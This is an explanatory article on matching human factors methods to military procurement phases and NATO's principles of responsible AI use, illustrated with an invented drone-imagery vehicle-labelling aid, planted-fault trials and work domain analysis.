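# Human factors methods for assuring military AI: matching methods to procurement phases and NATO's principles of responsible use

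## Human factors, the six NATO principles and the phases of military procurement

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study and design of how people work with equipment, procedures and each other. Much of the field developed around military aircraft. During the Second World War, the American psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated a series of accidents in which B-17 pilots on the runway raised the landing gear instead of the flaps. The two controls were close together and felt alike. Chapanis gave them different shapes so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. More training would have done little to help, because the layout made that mistake easy.

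Human factors specialists watch people at work, break their jobs into tasks, predict where errors will occur, try out prototypes with users and measure things such as workload and trust. When a defence ministry buys equipment, someone has to plan this work, pay for it and feed the results into the design. The British call this human factors integration, and Americans call it human systems integration.

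Usability is a narrower idea. It is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily given users reach given goals with a system in a given setting. The international standard ISO 9241-11 defines it in nearly the same terms. Usability therefore depends on the users, their goals and the setting. A screen that suits a rested analyst in an office may fail the same analyst seven hours into a night shift. A usable system can still be dangerous, because an AI tool will score well on speed and satisfaction if its users accept wrong answers quickly and contentedly. Human factors work on AI therefore also has to examine calibrated reliance, which means using a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) makes the related point that success with AI depends on effective human-machine teaming and clear governance as well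 as technical performance.

### The example system

All the worked examples below use one invented system. A drone films a district and sends the video to a ground station, where an image analyst watches it for an eight-hour shift. The analyst, a corporal two years out of training, must find military vehicles and report their type, place and time to an intelligence cell. The AI aid draws a box around each vehicle and adds a label (armoured vehicle, military lorry, civilian lorry, bus, car) and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The analyst accepts, corrects or rejects the label before any report leaves the station, and the software logs each choice. The aid has no link to a weapon, but a commander may order an attack based partly on a report. The setting is plausible, as NATO listed imagery analysis in early 2023 among the areas where it was piloting AI (NATO, 2023).

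People may die in an attack on a civilian lorry mislabelled as military, and friendly troops may drive into an armoured vehicle mislabelled as a bus. Less seriously, analysts spend minutes checking labels that turn out to be wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows why the analyst matters so much. Suppose a shift's footage contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. The aid recognises 90% of the military vehicles and mislabels 5% of the civilian ones as military. It therefore flags 18 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones, and only 27% of its 67 flags are right. Its supplier could still truthfully advertise an accuracy of 95%, because the aid labelled 949 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. What happens to the 49 mislabelled civilian vehicles depends on how well a tired corporal can spot the errors on a screen.

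### How a result becomes evidence

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim. The UK Ministry of Defence describes the activity as gathering evidence and structuring it into a logical argument, so that decision makers know how much confidence to place in a system. The ministry warns that without assurance, forces may field a system while it is still unsafe, or field it too late and lose the benefit. The written product is an assurance case, a structured argument linking a claim to its evidence.

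A human factors method produces a list of tasks, a table of possible errors, a score or a recording, none of which is such evidence on its own. To turn this output into evidence, the team first writes a claim that could prove false. For the example system, the claim might be that trained analysts on a normal shift reject at least 80% of the aid's wrong military labels. The team then picks a method that can test the claim, here a trial in which serving analysts work through realistic footage. It records who took part, which version of the software they used, how long they worked and what training they had. Finally, it reports the result with its uncertainty and argues what the result implies for real use, listing how the trial differed from it.

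Suppose the analysts in the trial saw 200 wrong military labels and rejected 170, or 85%. That is above the required rate, but the true rate could be just below it. Even if all 200 judgements were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 79% to 89%, and it is wider in practice because the judgements come from a small group of people whose skill varies. At 85%, about 7 of the 49 civilian vehicles in the earlier example would still reach the intelligence cell labelled as military. The trial is useful evidence, but it supports a weaker claim than the team set out to prove, and the team should use that weaker claim in the assurance case.

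The trial in this example is part of test and evaluation, the planned trials and judgements that inform a decision to buy, accept or field a system. Engineers distinguish between verification and validation within this process. Assaad and Hepworth (2025), in *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, define verification as checking whether a system complies with a specification, regulation or other imposed condition, and validation as gaining assurance that it meets the needs of the customer and other stakeholders. The aid could pass verification by meeting its 95% accuracy figure but fail validation because it doesn't meet the analyst's needs in use. Much human factors evidence is used for validation.

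The method's reliability and validity also need checking. A method is reliable if different analysts, or the same analyst using it twice, get the same result, and valid if that result matches what the method is meant to measure or predict. If two specialists would fill in an error-prediction table quite differently, the table is weak evidence.

### The six principles

NATO's defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy and its six Principles of Responsible Use in October 2021. In the public summary, NATO and its member states commit to following the principles at the various stages of an application's life cycle, both for systems they develop and for systems they consider deploying. The revised strategy of July 2024 did not change the list. Its summary names the six principles without restating them, so the 2021 version remains the text to work from. On the day of the revision,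 Breaking Defense (2024), a trade news outlet, reported that the alliance had released only a summary with few details, not the full strategy.

The principles are not legally binding. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, compares them with the American, British and other sets and treats them all as non-binding guidance, some of it more prudential than ethical. The principles are also too general for a project to apply directly, so a team has to turn each one into a question about its own system.

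Lawfulness means that NATO and its members will develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law where they apply. The project has to establish which laws govern this use and whether the people operating the system can comply with them. Lawyers can identify the laws, but whether operators can comply depends partly on what they can see and do in the time they have, which is a human factors question.

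Under responsibility and accountability, NATO promises "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The human factors questions are who answers for each decision and whether that person has the information, time and authority to make it. Liivoja finds two ideas under this heading, that people are involved while a system is in use and that they answer for what follows, and doubts that phrases like "appropriate levels" clarify the first. A test team cannot run a trial of "appropriate" until the project has said what it means for an analyst with twelve seconds per vehicle. In its 2024 revision, NATO lists accountability in human-machine teaming among the issues that merit its attention.

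The principle of explainability and traceability sets two requirements that a project should keep separate. AI applications must be appropriately understandable to people, and they must be transparent to review, which includes verification, assessment and validation at NATO or national level. The first concerns whether users understand what the output means and where the system tends to fail, and the second concerns whether an investigator could reconstruct what happened. Liivoja places a sensible limit on the first requirement, since humanitarian law does not require a soldier to know the physics of a projectile and sets no level of technical understanding for AI either. It does require constant care to spare civilians, and it is hard to see how personnel could take such care without understanding how a system might harm civilians. The corporal in the example therefore needs to know that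 the aid confuses lorries at dusk, but does not need to know the mathematics of neural networks.

NATO's reliability principle begins with explicit, well-defined use cases. Within those cases, and throughout the life cycle, the safety, security and robustness of the system are subject to testing and assurance. The question is therefore a double one: for exactly which use does the team have test results, and do they still hold? A trial over dry open country lends little support to use over a wooded suburb. (This is a different sense of the word from the reliability of a method, described above, and an assurance case that mixes them up will confuse its reviewers.)

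Governability is the principle closest to human factors, because it is the only one of the six whose text mentions human-machine interaction. Systems must serve their intended functions, allow people to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and allow them to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Governability overlaps with meaningful human control, the much-disputed condition that people can make informed choices in time to influence what a system does. An off switch alone is not enough, because the operator must also notice that something is wrong soon enough to use it. Liivoja notes that the principle goes beyond the law, since a system prone to causing friendly fire would break no rule of armed conflict but would still be a governability problem.

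For bias mitigation, NATO commits to proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in the development and use of AI and in data sets. In the same summary, NATO singles out bias against individual traits such as gender and ethnicity. A vehicle-labelling aid would more likely be biased by region. If the training video contained few of the pickup trucks common in one region, the aid would wrongly label vehicles there as military more often than vehicles elsewhere. A project team should ask which people are more often affected by the system's errors, and whether the way people use the system makes that better or worse.

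Unlike the British principles, NATO's do not include human-centricity, the duty to consider a system's effects on people. Liivoja reads the British principle as covering automation bias (the habit of deferring to a machine) and the loss of skills in the workforce. If a team using NATO's principles finds that its analysts are losing the ability to recognise vehicles unaided, it must make its own case for whether this important finding belongs under governability, responsibility or reliability.

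### The review board, the certification standard and the toolkit

NATO set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which defence ministers endorsed in October 2022, to help apply the principles to actual projects. Each member state nominates one person, who may come from government, academia, the private sector or civil society. NATO's *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* (2022) gives the board three jobs: to build trust, to turn the principles into usable standards and practices, and to give members a place to exchange information. It also requires that the board's products not create unnecessary barriers to adopting AI quickly.

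Within NATO's own bodies and commands, the leaders of AI projects are to assess themselves periodically against the principles, and will have to comply with the board's certification standard once the board issues it. Member states can choose whether to use the board's products. A British or Australian project therefore follows its own ministry's rules first, which in Britain means the directive JSP 936.

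The certification standard was the board's main promised product. NATO planned it as a process standard, which would certify how a team had worked rather than set pass marks for the finished system. The board began drafting it in February 2023, and NATO announced that the board would finish by the end of that year. The standard was to include quality controls that would translate the principles into concrete checks, notably for governability, traceability and reliability.

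Nearly three years after that deadline, there is no public sign that it has. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), updated on 30 November 2026, lists the February 2023 start but no completion. The annex of 56 standards in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) does not include the NATO document either, though a European Union agency could have omitted it for many reasons. NATO may have an internal version, but a project team should plan as if there were no NATO certificate to obtain. In *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, a briefing from alliance headquarters, Nguyen (2024) named one likely difficulty, which is that the technology is moving faster than its rules and standards.

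The board remains in place, and NATO still describes it as the focal point for governing responsible AI, but other parts of the apparatus have moved ahead. The 2024 revision called for an alliance-wide testing network, and in March 2026 a NATO range in Latvia began its first testing, evaluation, validation and verification campaign for uncrewed systems. NATO is also fielding AI. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* reports that the alliance's AI-enabled command platform has received full security accreditation. That accreditation concerns the protection of information and networks, so it cannot replace evidence on the six principles.

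The third item, the toolkit, exists but is hard to obtain. In late 2024 Matthew Johnson, then the Pentagon's director of responsible AI, told a conference that his team had worked with NATO to develop a version of its Responsible AI Toolkit and had mapped it to NATO's principles and life cycle. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*, he added afterwards that the NATO version was not publicly available, and there is no sign of a release since.

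The American original, an interactive checklist, is open to anyone and gives a fair idea of the approach. *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, 2025) shows questions that users can sort by life-cycle stage and project role, an assessment that identifies risks and opportunities, and links to tools for dealing with them. The answers help to document an assurance case. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) now calls the checklist the AI Assurance Toolkit and describes it as a self-evaluation resource, which means that a team filling it in is assessing its own work. The team can use the checklist to identify which evidence to look for, but somebody still has to run the trial that produces it.

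A team without access to the NATO edition can use the American one and do the mapping itself. The US principles (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, governable) closely match five of NATO's, as Liivoja shows in a side-by-side comparison. NATO's sixth principle, lawfulness, has no US counterpart because the Pentagon takes compliance with the law as given rather than listing it as a separate principle.

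### The phases of procurement

The principles apply across the life cycle, so a team needs to know which phase it is in. The phases here are those of CADMID, the cycle the UK Ministry of Defence adopted in the late 1990s: concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, in-service and disposal.

In the concept phase, the ministry works out what it needs and why, and sketches options, which may include buying nothing. For the example system, this is when somebody should watch analysts work to find out whether labelling vehicles is what slows them down. The phase ends with an approval point traditionally called Initial Gate.

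The assessment phase narrows the options and reduces risk. The team decides which tasks go to the machine and which to the analyst, and writes requirements that can be tested in a later trial. At Main Gate, senior approvers then commit most of the money against targets for performance, cost and time. Adding a requirement about human performance after this point usually costs far more, because it will not be in the contract.

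In the demonstration phase, the supplier develops the system, and the customer's people test it in simulations and then in the field. Manufacture follows, which for a tank means a production line but for software means only installing the product, connecting it to other equipment, training the users and deciding whether to accept it. Assaad and Hepworth warn that a platform that works on its own may still fail as part of the whole system. They want the tests at this stage to include the commander and other operators, and the effectiveness of their training.

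In service, analysts use the aid in their real work. Their habits change, the enemy repaints its lorries, and the supplier retrains the model. Disposal takes the system out of use. With AI, this raises new questions, such as who keeps the logs that an investigator may want in five years, and whether the analysts can still do the job unaided.

Other countries cut the same work at different joints. The matches below are approximate.

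| CADMID | Australian capability life cycle | NATO system life cycle | US major capability acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Strategy and concepts | Pre-concept, concept | Materiel solution analysis |
| Assessment | Risk mitigation and requirement setting | Late concept, early development | Technology maturation and risk reduction |
| Demonstration | Acquisition | Development | Engineering and manufacturing development |
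| Manufacture | Acquisition | Production | Production and deployment |
| In-service | In-service and disposal | Utilisation, support | Operations and support |
| Disposal | In-service and disposal | Retirement | Disposal, at the end of operations and support |

The right-hand column fits ships and aircraft. The example system would more likely follow the separate US software pathway, which has only a planning phase and an execution phase, and in which software is expected to be released to users at least once a year. Assaad and Hepworth also use a shorter cycle of plan, design, develop and deploy. They repeat the same three activities in each phase: a check of legal and policy requirements, a risk assessment, and work on training, education and human-system integration. This repetition is useful because a table like this one can make human factors look like something a team does only once.

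### Shorter cycles and the time for human factors work

Governments have been trying to speed up procurement. The UK's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 set target times for reaching a contract: two years for major platforms, one year for modular upgrades and three months for rapid purchases of commercial technology. In the United States, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the software pathway the preferred route for buying software in March 2025, and in November announced a wider overhaul that prioritises speed of delivery and puts executives in charge of whole portfolios of programmes. Australia's change is less directly about speed and mainly affects who runs the work. It announced in December 2025 that it would merge its three acquisition groups, as a step towards an independent delivery agency in 2027.

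Under NATO's Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which leaders endorsed in June 2025, members aim to adopt new technological products and integrate them into their forces within 24 months at most. NATO says the plan helps members improve their procedures, commit resources and accept risk. Under the plan, NATO also foresees standards of approval that build trust.

These targets constrain human factors work at different points, as a rough schedule for the example system shows. Observing analysts and breaking down their tasks would take eight weeks, writing and agreeing requirements six, three rounds of prototype testing twelve, and a proper trial another twelve, including the time to recruit serving analysts and obtain ethical approval. The total of 38 weeks is based on invented figures, and a well-connected team might be faster.

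The work fits comfortably within 24 months if it starts at the beginning. It does not fit a three-month limit on reaching a contract, because observation and requirements alone take 14 weeks and the contract is due in 13. In that case, the contract will probably specify the aid's accuracy and leave out the analyst's performance. Quarterly model updates are also a problem, because a twelve-week trial of each version would end about a week before the next one arrives.

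Part of the answer is to share work across purchases. The way analysts search video changes more slowly than the software does, so a ministry can study it once, keep the study up to date and give it to every project that needs it. It can keep a pool of analysts and a fixed library of test footage available, and reserve the full trial for updates that change the analyst's task or the pattern of the aid's errors. Repeated releases also help, because a team that would once have tested a near-final product, too late to change much, can now watch people use an early version and fix the problems it finds in the next.

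The drawback is that evidence goes out of date. If analysts rejected 85% of the wrong labels from version one, that figure is weak evidence about version two until someone shows that the new model makes similar mistakes and that analysts respond to them similarly. An assurance case for a system that changes every few months therefore has to include, for each result, the version it came from and the kind of change that would invalidate it.

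## How methods are matched to phases and principles

A team that starts with a familiar method usually collects only the evidence that method can provide. Questionnaires are cheap and quick, so a project can easily reach acceptance with plenty of satisfaction scores but no evidence about whether an analyst could stop the system in time. It is safer to start with the principle, decide what the team needs to observe, and then choose the method.

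### The matching procedure

1. Take one principle and pick out a single promise from its text. Most of the six contain several.
2. Turn the promise into a claim about particular people using a particular system, with a setting and a number.
3. Ask what someone would have to observe to believe the claim, and what they would have to observe to give it up.
4. Choose a method that produces that observation. If several do, prefer the one with the best evidence behind it, then the cheapest.
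5. List what the method needs, such as footage, a prototype or trained users, and place it in the earliest phase in which all of these exist.

An early result is worth more, because before Main Gate it can still become a requirement in the contract.

Governability requires that people can disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. Suppose that at dusk the aid in the example starts labelling one civilian vehicle in three as military, instead of the usual one in twenty. About 20 civilian vehicles pass in ten minutes, so the analyst would see about seven wrong military labels in that time instead of one. If analysts kept rejecting 85% of them, one civilian vehicle would reach the intelligence cell labelled as military every ten minutes. The project decides that it can accept at most one, so it claims that at least 80% of trained analysts, six hours into a shift, turn the labels off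 within ten minutes of the fault starting.

To test this, the team has to watch and time analysts who don't know that a fault is coming. That rules out several cheaper methods. An expert who inspects the screen can confirm that the off switch is easy to find, but not that a tired analyst will notice a reason to use it. A questionnaire records only how confident analysts feel. Logs from real operations would eventually show how analysts respond to a fault, but only after the false reports had gone out. The team therefore chooses a simulated shift with a planted fault.

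The simulation needs recorded footage, a screen, trained analysts and labels that contain errors at planned points. A programmer can script the labels without the real aid, so a small version of the trial can run in the assessment phase. The version with the supplier's software has to wait for the demonstration phase.

Small early trials are much better at exposing a bad design than at confirming a good one. Each analyst can be surprised only once, so 20 analysts give 20 observations. If only 9 of them turn the labels off in time, the 95% interval for all analysts runs from about 26% to 66%. This is below the claimed 80%, so the claim has failed, and there is still time to require something better, such as a warning when an analyst's rejections suddenly rise. If 18 succeed, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the claim is still unproven. At that success rate, the team would need slightly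 more than 60 analysts to prove it, and few forces could spare that many.

The team should also interview the analysts who left the labels on. Some will have missed the fault, but others may have seen it and assumed they needed a sergeant's permission to act, which is a finding about responsibility and accountability. One trial can provide evidence on two principles, provided the team writes both claims before the trial starts.

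### Where the candidate methods come from

Human factors has many methods, but specialists developed most of them for cockpits, control rooms and ships, and left little guidance on using them for AI in defence. Salmon, King and colleagues (2024) address this gap in *A framework of human factors methods*. The researchers, from two Queensland universities and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, developed the framework by reviewing existing methods and holding a series of workshops. It lists activities for the whole defence life cycle and methods that a team could apply in each phase, with the aim of making AI safe, ethical and usable.

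Salmon and his co-authors found many points in the life cycle at which a team could assess ethical principles. They argue for applying human factors methods early, but the tools for doing so are weak. The work they say remains includes developing methods for considering ethical principles while a force is identifying what capability it needs (the concept phase, in British terms) and applying the framework itself. In 2024 the framework was a reasoned proposal from people who knew the methods well, but its value on a real programme had not yet been shown.

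Few methods fit the early phases, but a team can work through ethical questions before there is anything to test. DSTG, the same Australian defence science group, used an earlier workshop to develop a method for examining the ethics of military AI, organised into five facets and twenty topics. Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022), in *Case Study*, applied it to a tactical command and control system that existed only as an idea. One case study can't show that a second team would raise the same questions about the same idea.

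A NATO research group, HFM-330, also identified 17 methods for securing human control of AI-based systems. The group, part of the alliance's Human Factors and Medicine panel, spent four years on meaningful human control. Its final report, NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025 and was released the following month. According to Nordic Defence Sector, a trade news site, the methods range from design guidelines to organisational training and metrics for situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next). The group says there is no universal solution and hopes the methods will be a basis for further research. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* likewise describes them as potential approaches, so a project that picks one still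 has to find out how well it works.

The list is broad because the group sees human control as something that depends on people, equipment and organisation together, and that needs attention throughout a system's life. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, explain the idea using the group's work. Both are at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and Boardman was a member of HFM-330. They break control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree:

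- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- the ability to change what the system does, live or by setting limits beforehand
- time to decide and act
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system's state and the quality of its information
- the ability to predict how the system will behave

Someone who scores low on these has what diplomats now call nominal control. They are present mainly to satisfy a policy, cannot really affect the outcome, and may still take the blame.

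The opening chapter of the HFM-330 report relates human control to NATO's principles, and the six dimensions suggest how they are connected. Time and the ability to change the system's behaviour bear most directly on governability, while understanding and predicting the system bear on explainability. Freedom of choice bears on responsibility, since a person with only one option can hardly answer for choosing it. Understanding the situation bears on lawfulness, since an analyst who misunderstands it cannot take the care that the law requires. None of the dimensions covers traceability (whether an investigator could reconstruct events afterwards) or bias (whether errors fall more heavily on one region or group). A project could therefore give its analysts excellent control over the aid and still have poor evidence on both.

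The group's "bowtie" model deals with how the methods relate to one another. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, develop it step by step. They put meaningful human control at the centre of a map and connect it with related ideas such as ability, authority, responsibility and accountability. The map starts from one person working with one machine and widens to linked systems, organisations, societies and finally the planet. (Safety engineers use the same name for an unrelated diagram, which has a hazard in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other.)

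Flemisch and his co-authors use dogs to distinguish effective control from meaningful control. A drug dealer may control an attack dog very effectively. Control of a well-trained police dog is both effective and meaningful because of the social and ethical setting around the handler.

The wider levels also matter in the example system. Suppose the unit cut each shift from three analysts to one when the aid arrived. The corporal can still turn the labels off, but most of the footage would then go unwatched, so in practice the labels stay on. A usability test at the corporal's desk would miss this problem because it lies in staffing, one level up. The bowtie is a useful reminder to check the wider levels, but it only maps relationships. It doesn't measure anything or show which method to use in a given month.

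The Australian framework is more practical for a project manager because it is arranged by phase and shows what to do next, while the NATO group's model is better for finding a level that everyone has overlooked. Both say that the work has to begin early and continue through the system's life. Their agreement is not fully independent, because Kate Devitt co-authored the Australian framework and was also a member of HFM-330. A third option for buyers is the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a Danish university toolkit with nine life-cycle stages, including procurement.

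### Phases and principles in one table

The table below sets the six phases against the six principles. A dagger marks an activity that Boardman and McNeish place at about that point in the life cycle. The match is approximate because their stages don't follow CADMID. Their design and development stage corresponds to CADMID's concept and assessment phases, testing to demonstration and manufacture, training to manufacture and in-service, and mission execution and debriefing to in-service.

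Entries without a dagger are inferred from what each method can be used to observe. Every pairing of a method with a principle is inferred the same way, because Boardman and McNeish sort activities by stage and by who carries them out, not by principle.

| Phase | Lawfulness | Responsibility and accountability | Explainability and traceability | Reliability | Governability | Bias mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
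| Concept | Scenario walk-through with legal advisers | Interviews about who decides what | Analysis of user needs† | Analysis of the context of use† | Interviews about past failures | Analysis of who would bear the errors |
| Assessment | Task analysis† of checks the law requires | Function allocation† | Usability test† of a mock-up | Error prediction; failure modes analysis† | Human control requirements†; planted-fault trial on a mock-up | Training data review† with serving analysts |
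| Demonstration | Simulated trial of decisions the law governs | Simulated trial with the whole reporting chain | Comprehension and situation awareness measures | User trial across all intended settings† | User test of the control requirements† | Bias assessment†, with error and acceptance rates by region |
| Manufacture | Trial results for the legal review† | Walk-through of operating procedures | Reconstruction of one report from the logs | Acceptance test with connected systems† | Test of trained operators and commanders† | Check of training exercises for missing regions |
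| In-service | Monitoring of compliance† | Check of records of who was responsible† | Review of system behaviour after use† | Retest after the model is retrained† | Incident analysis†; reports of lost control† | Comparison of analysts' corrections by region |
| Disposal | None | Interviews at handover | Retrieval exercise on archived logs | Test of analysts working unaided | Rehearsal of the return to manual work | None |

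Of the 36 cells, 19 contain at least one activity marked with a dagger, 15 are based only on inference, and two have no obvious human factors method. The sourced entries are concentrated in the assessment and in-service rows. The disposal row is entirely inferred because Boardman and McNeish's life cycle has no disposal stage. Their life cycle also has no separate stage for deciding whether to buy anything, which partly explains why the concept row has so few sourced entries. The small number is also consistent with the shortage of early methods that Salmon and his colleagues describe.

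Some entries are only partly human factors methods. Engineers normally lead a training data review, and lawyers conduct the legal review of a weapon. Human factors specialists contribute by bringing in people who know the work, such as an analyst who can point out that the training footage contains no pickup trucks, or by supplying trial results that the reviewers would otherwise lack.

A cell is a starting point for a search. "Function allocation" under responsibility, for example, covers every way of dividing work between the analyst and the aid. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2025) compares five such arrangements on interaction design, testing and accountability, which is roughly the detail a team needs before it can write a contract. The same method may also appear in different cells, where it tests different claims. A simulated shift can test whether analysts notice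 a fault, understand a label or know who may overrule them, but a team that designs it for only one of these will probably learn little about the others.

### Grading the evidence for a method

The table does not show that any method works. Even an apparently simple choice of method can be hard. For example, *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) points out that better situation awareness is a common requirement for systems under test, but testers have no single standard way of measuring it, so measurement is uneven and sometimes poor. Two project teams could both report that they had "assessed situation awareness" after doing quite different things.

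Grading a method separately on reliability, validity and use in trials with military AI helps a reviewer see what its reputation is based on. The grade is a working convention, not an established scale.

For reliability, a method is *good* if at least two independent studies found that analysts agree with one another, or with themselves on a second attempt, clearly more often than chance. It is *limited* if there is only one such study or the results conflict, *poor* if studies found agreement close to chance, and *untested* if there are no studies. Validity uses the same four ratings for how well a method's results match what it claims to measure or predict, such as errors that users later made. The last part is *yes* if someone has published a trial in which military personnel used an AI-enabled military system, *close* if the trial had military users without AI or AI with civilian users,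 and *no* otherwise. A method with solid agreement between analysts, one validation study and trials only in conventional cockpits would be rated *good, limited, close*.

The comparison with chance is easy to neglect. Suppose two specialists each review the same 100 steps of the analyst's job and mark 10 as error-prone. Only 2 of their marked steps are the same, so they would send the designers to fix largely different problems. Yet they could truthfully report 84% agreement, because they also agree on the 82 steps that both left unmarked. Two people marking 10 steps each at random would agree on 82% on average. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is 2 divided by 18, or 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

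Trials with military AI form a separate part of the grade because a method with a good record elsewhere may not work as well on military AI. A method that predicts slips with switches and dials deals with a fixed machine, whereas an AI aid may make different mistakes after each update. Its users can also err by agreeing with it when it is wrong, which looks like normal work on a recording. The grade covers only the method, so a twenty-minute trial with twelve office volunteers will produce weak evidence about night shifts even if the method scores well.

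### The same principle in different settings

The table has a single column for explainability, but *Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025) argues that its meaning depends on the context. The paper compares an underwater vehicle with a satellite. The underwater vehicle has to classify a possible mine from noisy signals, often within moments, and a mistake may be fatal. Its operators need confidence levels and explanations they can use on the spot. A satellite follows a predictable orbit, and a decision about avoiding a collision usually unfolds over hours or days, so its operators can examine the calculations at length before and after the decision. A comprehension test under time pressure is therefore good evidence of explainability for the underwater vehicle but nearly irrelevant for the satellite.

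Meerveld and Lindelauf propose the Military AI Responsibility Contextualization (MARC) framework. It defines 75 contexts by combining five domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), five types of operation (offensive and defensive, each with or without physical force, plus service and support) and three phases of conflict (peace, the grey zone below open war, and high-intensity warfare). For each context, operators, planners, engineers, lawyers and ethicists analyse a case, discuss which values are at stake and agree on possible courses of action, which go into a shared online repository. Meerveld and Lindelauf also want a database of military AI incidents, so that failures in a context can be used to correct its guidance.

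The example system could be used in 12 contexts. It involves two domains, because the drone flies but the vehicles are on land. It also involves two types of operation, because labelling the vehicles is a support task unless a commander uses the report to order an attack. The aid might be in use in any of the three phases of conflict. At twelve weeks for a full trial, testing each context separately would take 144 weeks, well beyond the 24 months in which NATO members aim to adopt a new product. Meerveld and Lindelauf accept that real missions cross the boundaries between contexts and suggest combining them where necessary, which a project would have to do to finish in time.

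MARC's dimensions are also a rough guide to what matters for a human factors trial. Watching an empty desert and watching a crowded city can fall into the same one of the 75 contexts, although the city has far more civilian lorries and so far more chances to mislabel one. In the comparison of mines and satellites, the important differences are mostly in the time available, the quality of the data and the consequences of a mistake. The domain is a proxy for these factors, and sometimes a poor one. The policy note illustrates the framework with cases on cyber defence, deepfakes and drone swarms, but it reports no test of whether two teams would place the same system in the same contexts.

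The objection is still valid, however. *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain*, the journal paper that presents MARC, describes the resulting problem as normative uncertainty, in which people know the principles but still don't know what responsible use requires in a particular operation. The second step of the matching procedure should address this problem. The setting in each claim should specify the time available, the likely consequence of an error, and the people and vehicles nearby. The team should run a separate trial only where a change in one of these could change the result.

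The method also has to change when no operator can intervene while the system is acting. Meerveld and Lindelauf describe software agents that defend a network faster than anyone could approve their actions, and Boardman and McNeish make the same point about close-in defence against missiles and about drones that have lost their radio link. Timing an operator's intervention is useless in these cases. People exercise control beforehand, by setting limits on where, when and how the system may act. In a suitable trial, the planners who set those limits predict what the system will do in unfamiliar scenarios, and evaluators compare the predictions with what it does.

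The planted-fault trial is still the right method for the vehicle-labelling aid, but its ten-minute limit may be too long for heavy fighting. In peacetime monitoring, a commander might wait an hour for a second source before acting on a report, whereas in heavy fighting the same report could lead to a strike in four minutes. An analyst who turned the labels off after nine minutes would pass the trial but be too late to prevent that strike.

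## Concept phase: studying the work and the people affected

In the concept phase, a team can study the current work and the people it affects before it writes requirements or has a screen to test. Analysts are already searching drone video, commanders are acting on their reports, and people in the district are living with the results.

It is difficult to know what to ask an expert. A blog post, *Work Domain Analysis* (2024), gives the hypothetical example of a new graduate who joins a project on decision aids for air operations centres and asks the resident expert on time-sensitive targets for everything he needs to know about them. The question is so broad that the expert has no obvious place to begin. Each method below replaces it with narrower questions.

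### Work domain analysis

Work domain analysis maps the purposes of a job and the resources people have for doing it, but not the steps they take. It is the first part of cognitive work analysis, a framework that Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues developed at Risø, a Danish nuclear research laboratory. In *Cognitive Work Analysis*, Naikar (2011) writes that the framework arose because accidents still happened even though the group could build extremely reliable hardware. The researchers examined 29 nuclear and 100 air transport cases and attributed about three quarters of them to human error. The errors occurred when workers met situations that designers had not foreseen. In nearly all cases, the workers could have coped if they had known the system's actual state.

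Written procedures can't cover unforeseen situations, so the method describes the setting instead. Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005), in *Work Domain Analysis*, explain the difference with a house. Someone who studies the residents' tasks will record that they come in through the front door, and may miss that they climb through a window when they forget their keys. Someone who maps the doors and windows has covered both. (Hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a job into goals and steps, comes into its own in the assessment phase.)

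The map usually has five levels. The table fills them in for the vehicle-reporting job as it stands before anyone buys the AI aid.

| Level | What it contains | Entries for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the work is for, and outside limits on it | A true picture of military vehicles in the district, obtained lawfully |
| Values and priority measures | How people judge progress towards the purposes | Protecting civilians (civilian vehicles reported as military); protecting friendly troops (military vehicles missed); speed (minutes from sighting to report) |
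| Functions | What has to happen to achieve the purposes | Finding vehicles; telling military from civilian; reporting |
| Processes | What the objects can and cannot do | Live view from above; replay of earlier footage; a second viewing angle; comparison with known types |
| Objects | The physical things available | Drone and camera; video store; radio link to the drone crew; reference images; reporting software |

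Lines connect each entry to the reasons for it on the level above and to the ways people achieve it on the level below. For example, the function of telling military vehicles from civilian ones is there to protect civilians and friendly troops. Analysts do it by replaying footage, asking the drone crew for another angle and comparing the vehicle with reference images. A full map also has a second axis, which divides the system into subsystems and components.

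The team can now add the proposed aid as a new object and follow the lines. The aid labels vehicles quickly, which helps the analyst find them and work faster. It protects civilians only if the analyst can catch its wrong labels, which requires the replay and the second angle. If the supplier's screen has no replay window, and the unit cuts back radio calls to the drone crew because the aid is so fast, the analyst loses two of the three means of checking. The team would not see this loss in an accuracy figure.

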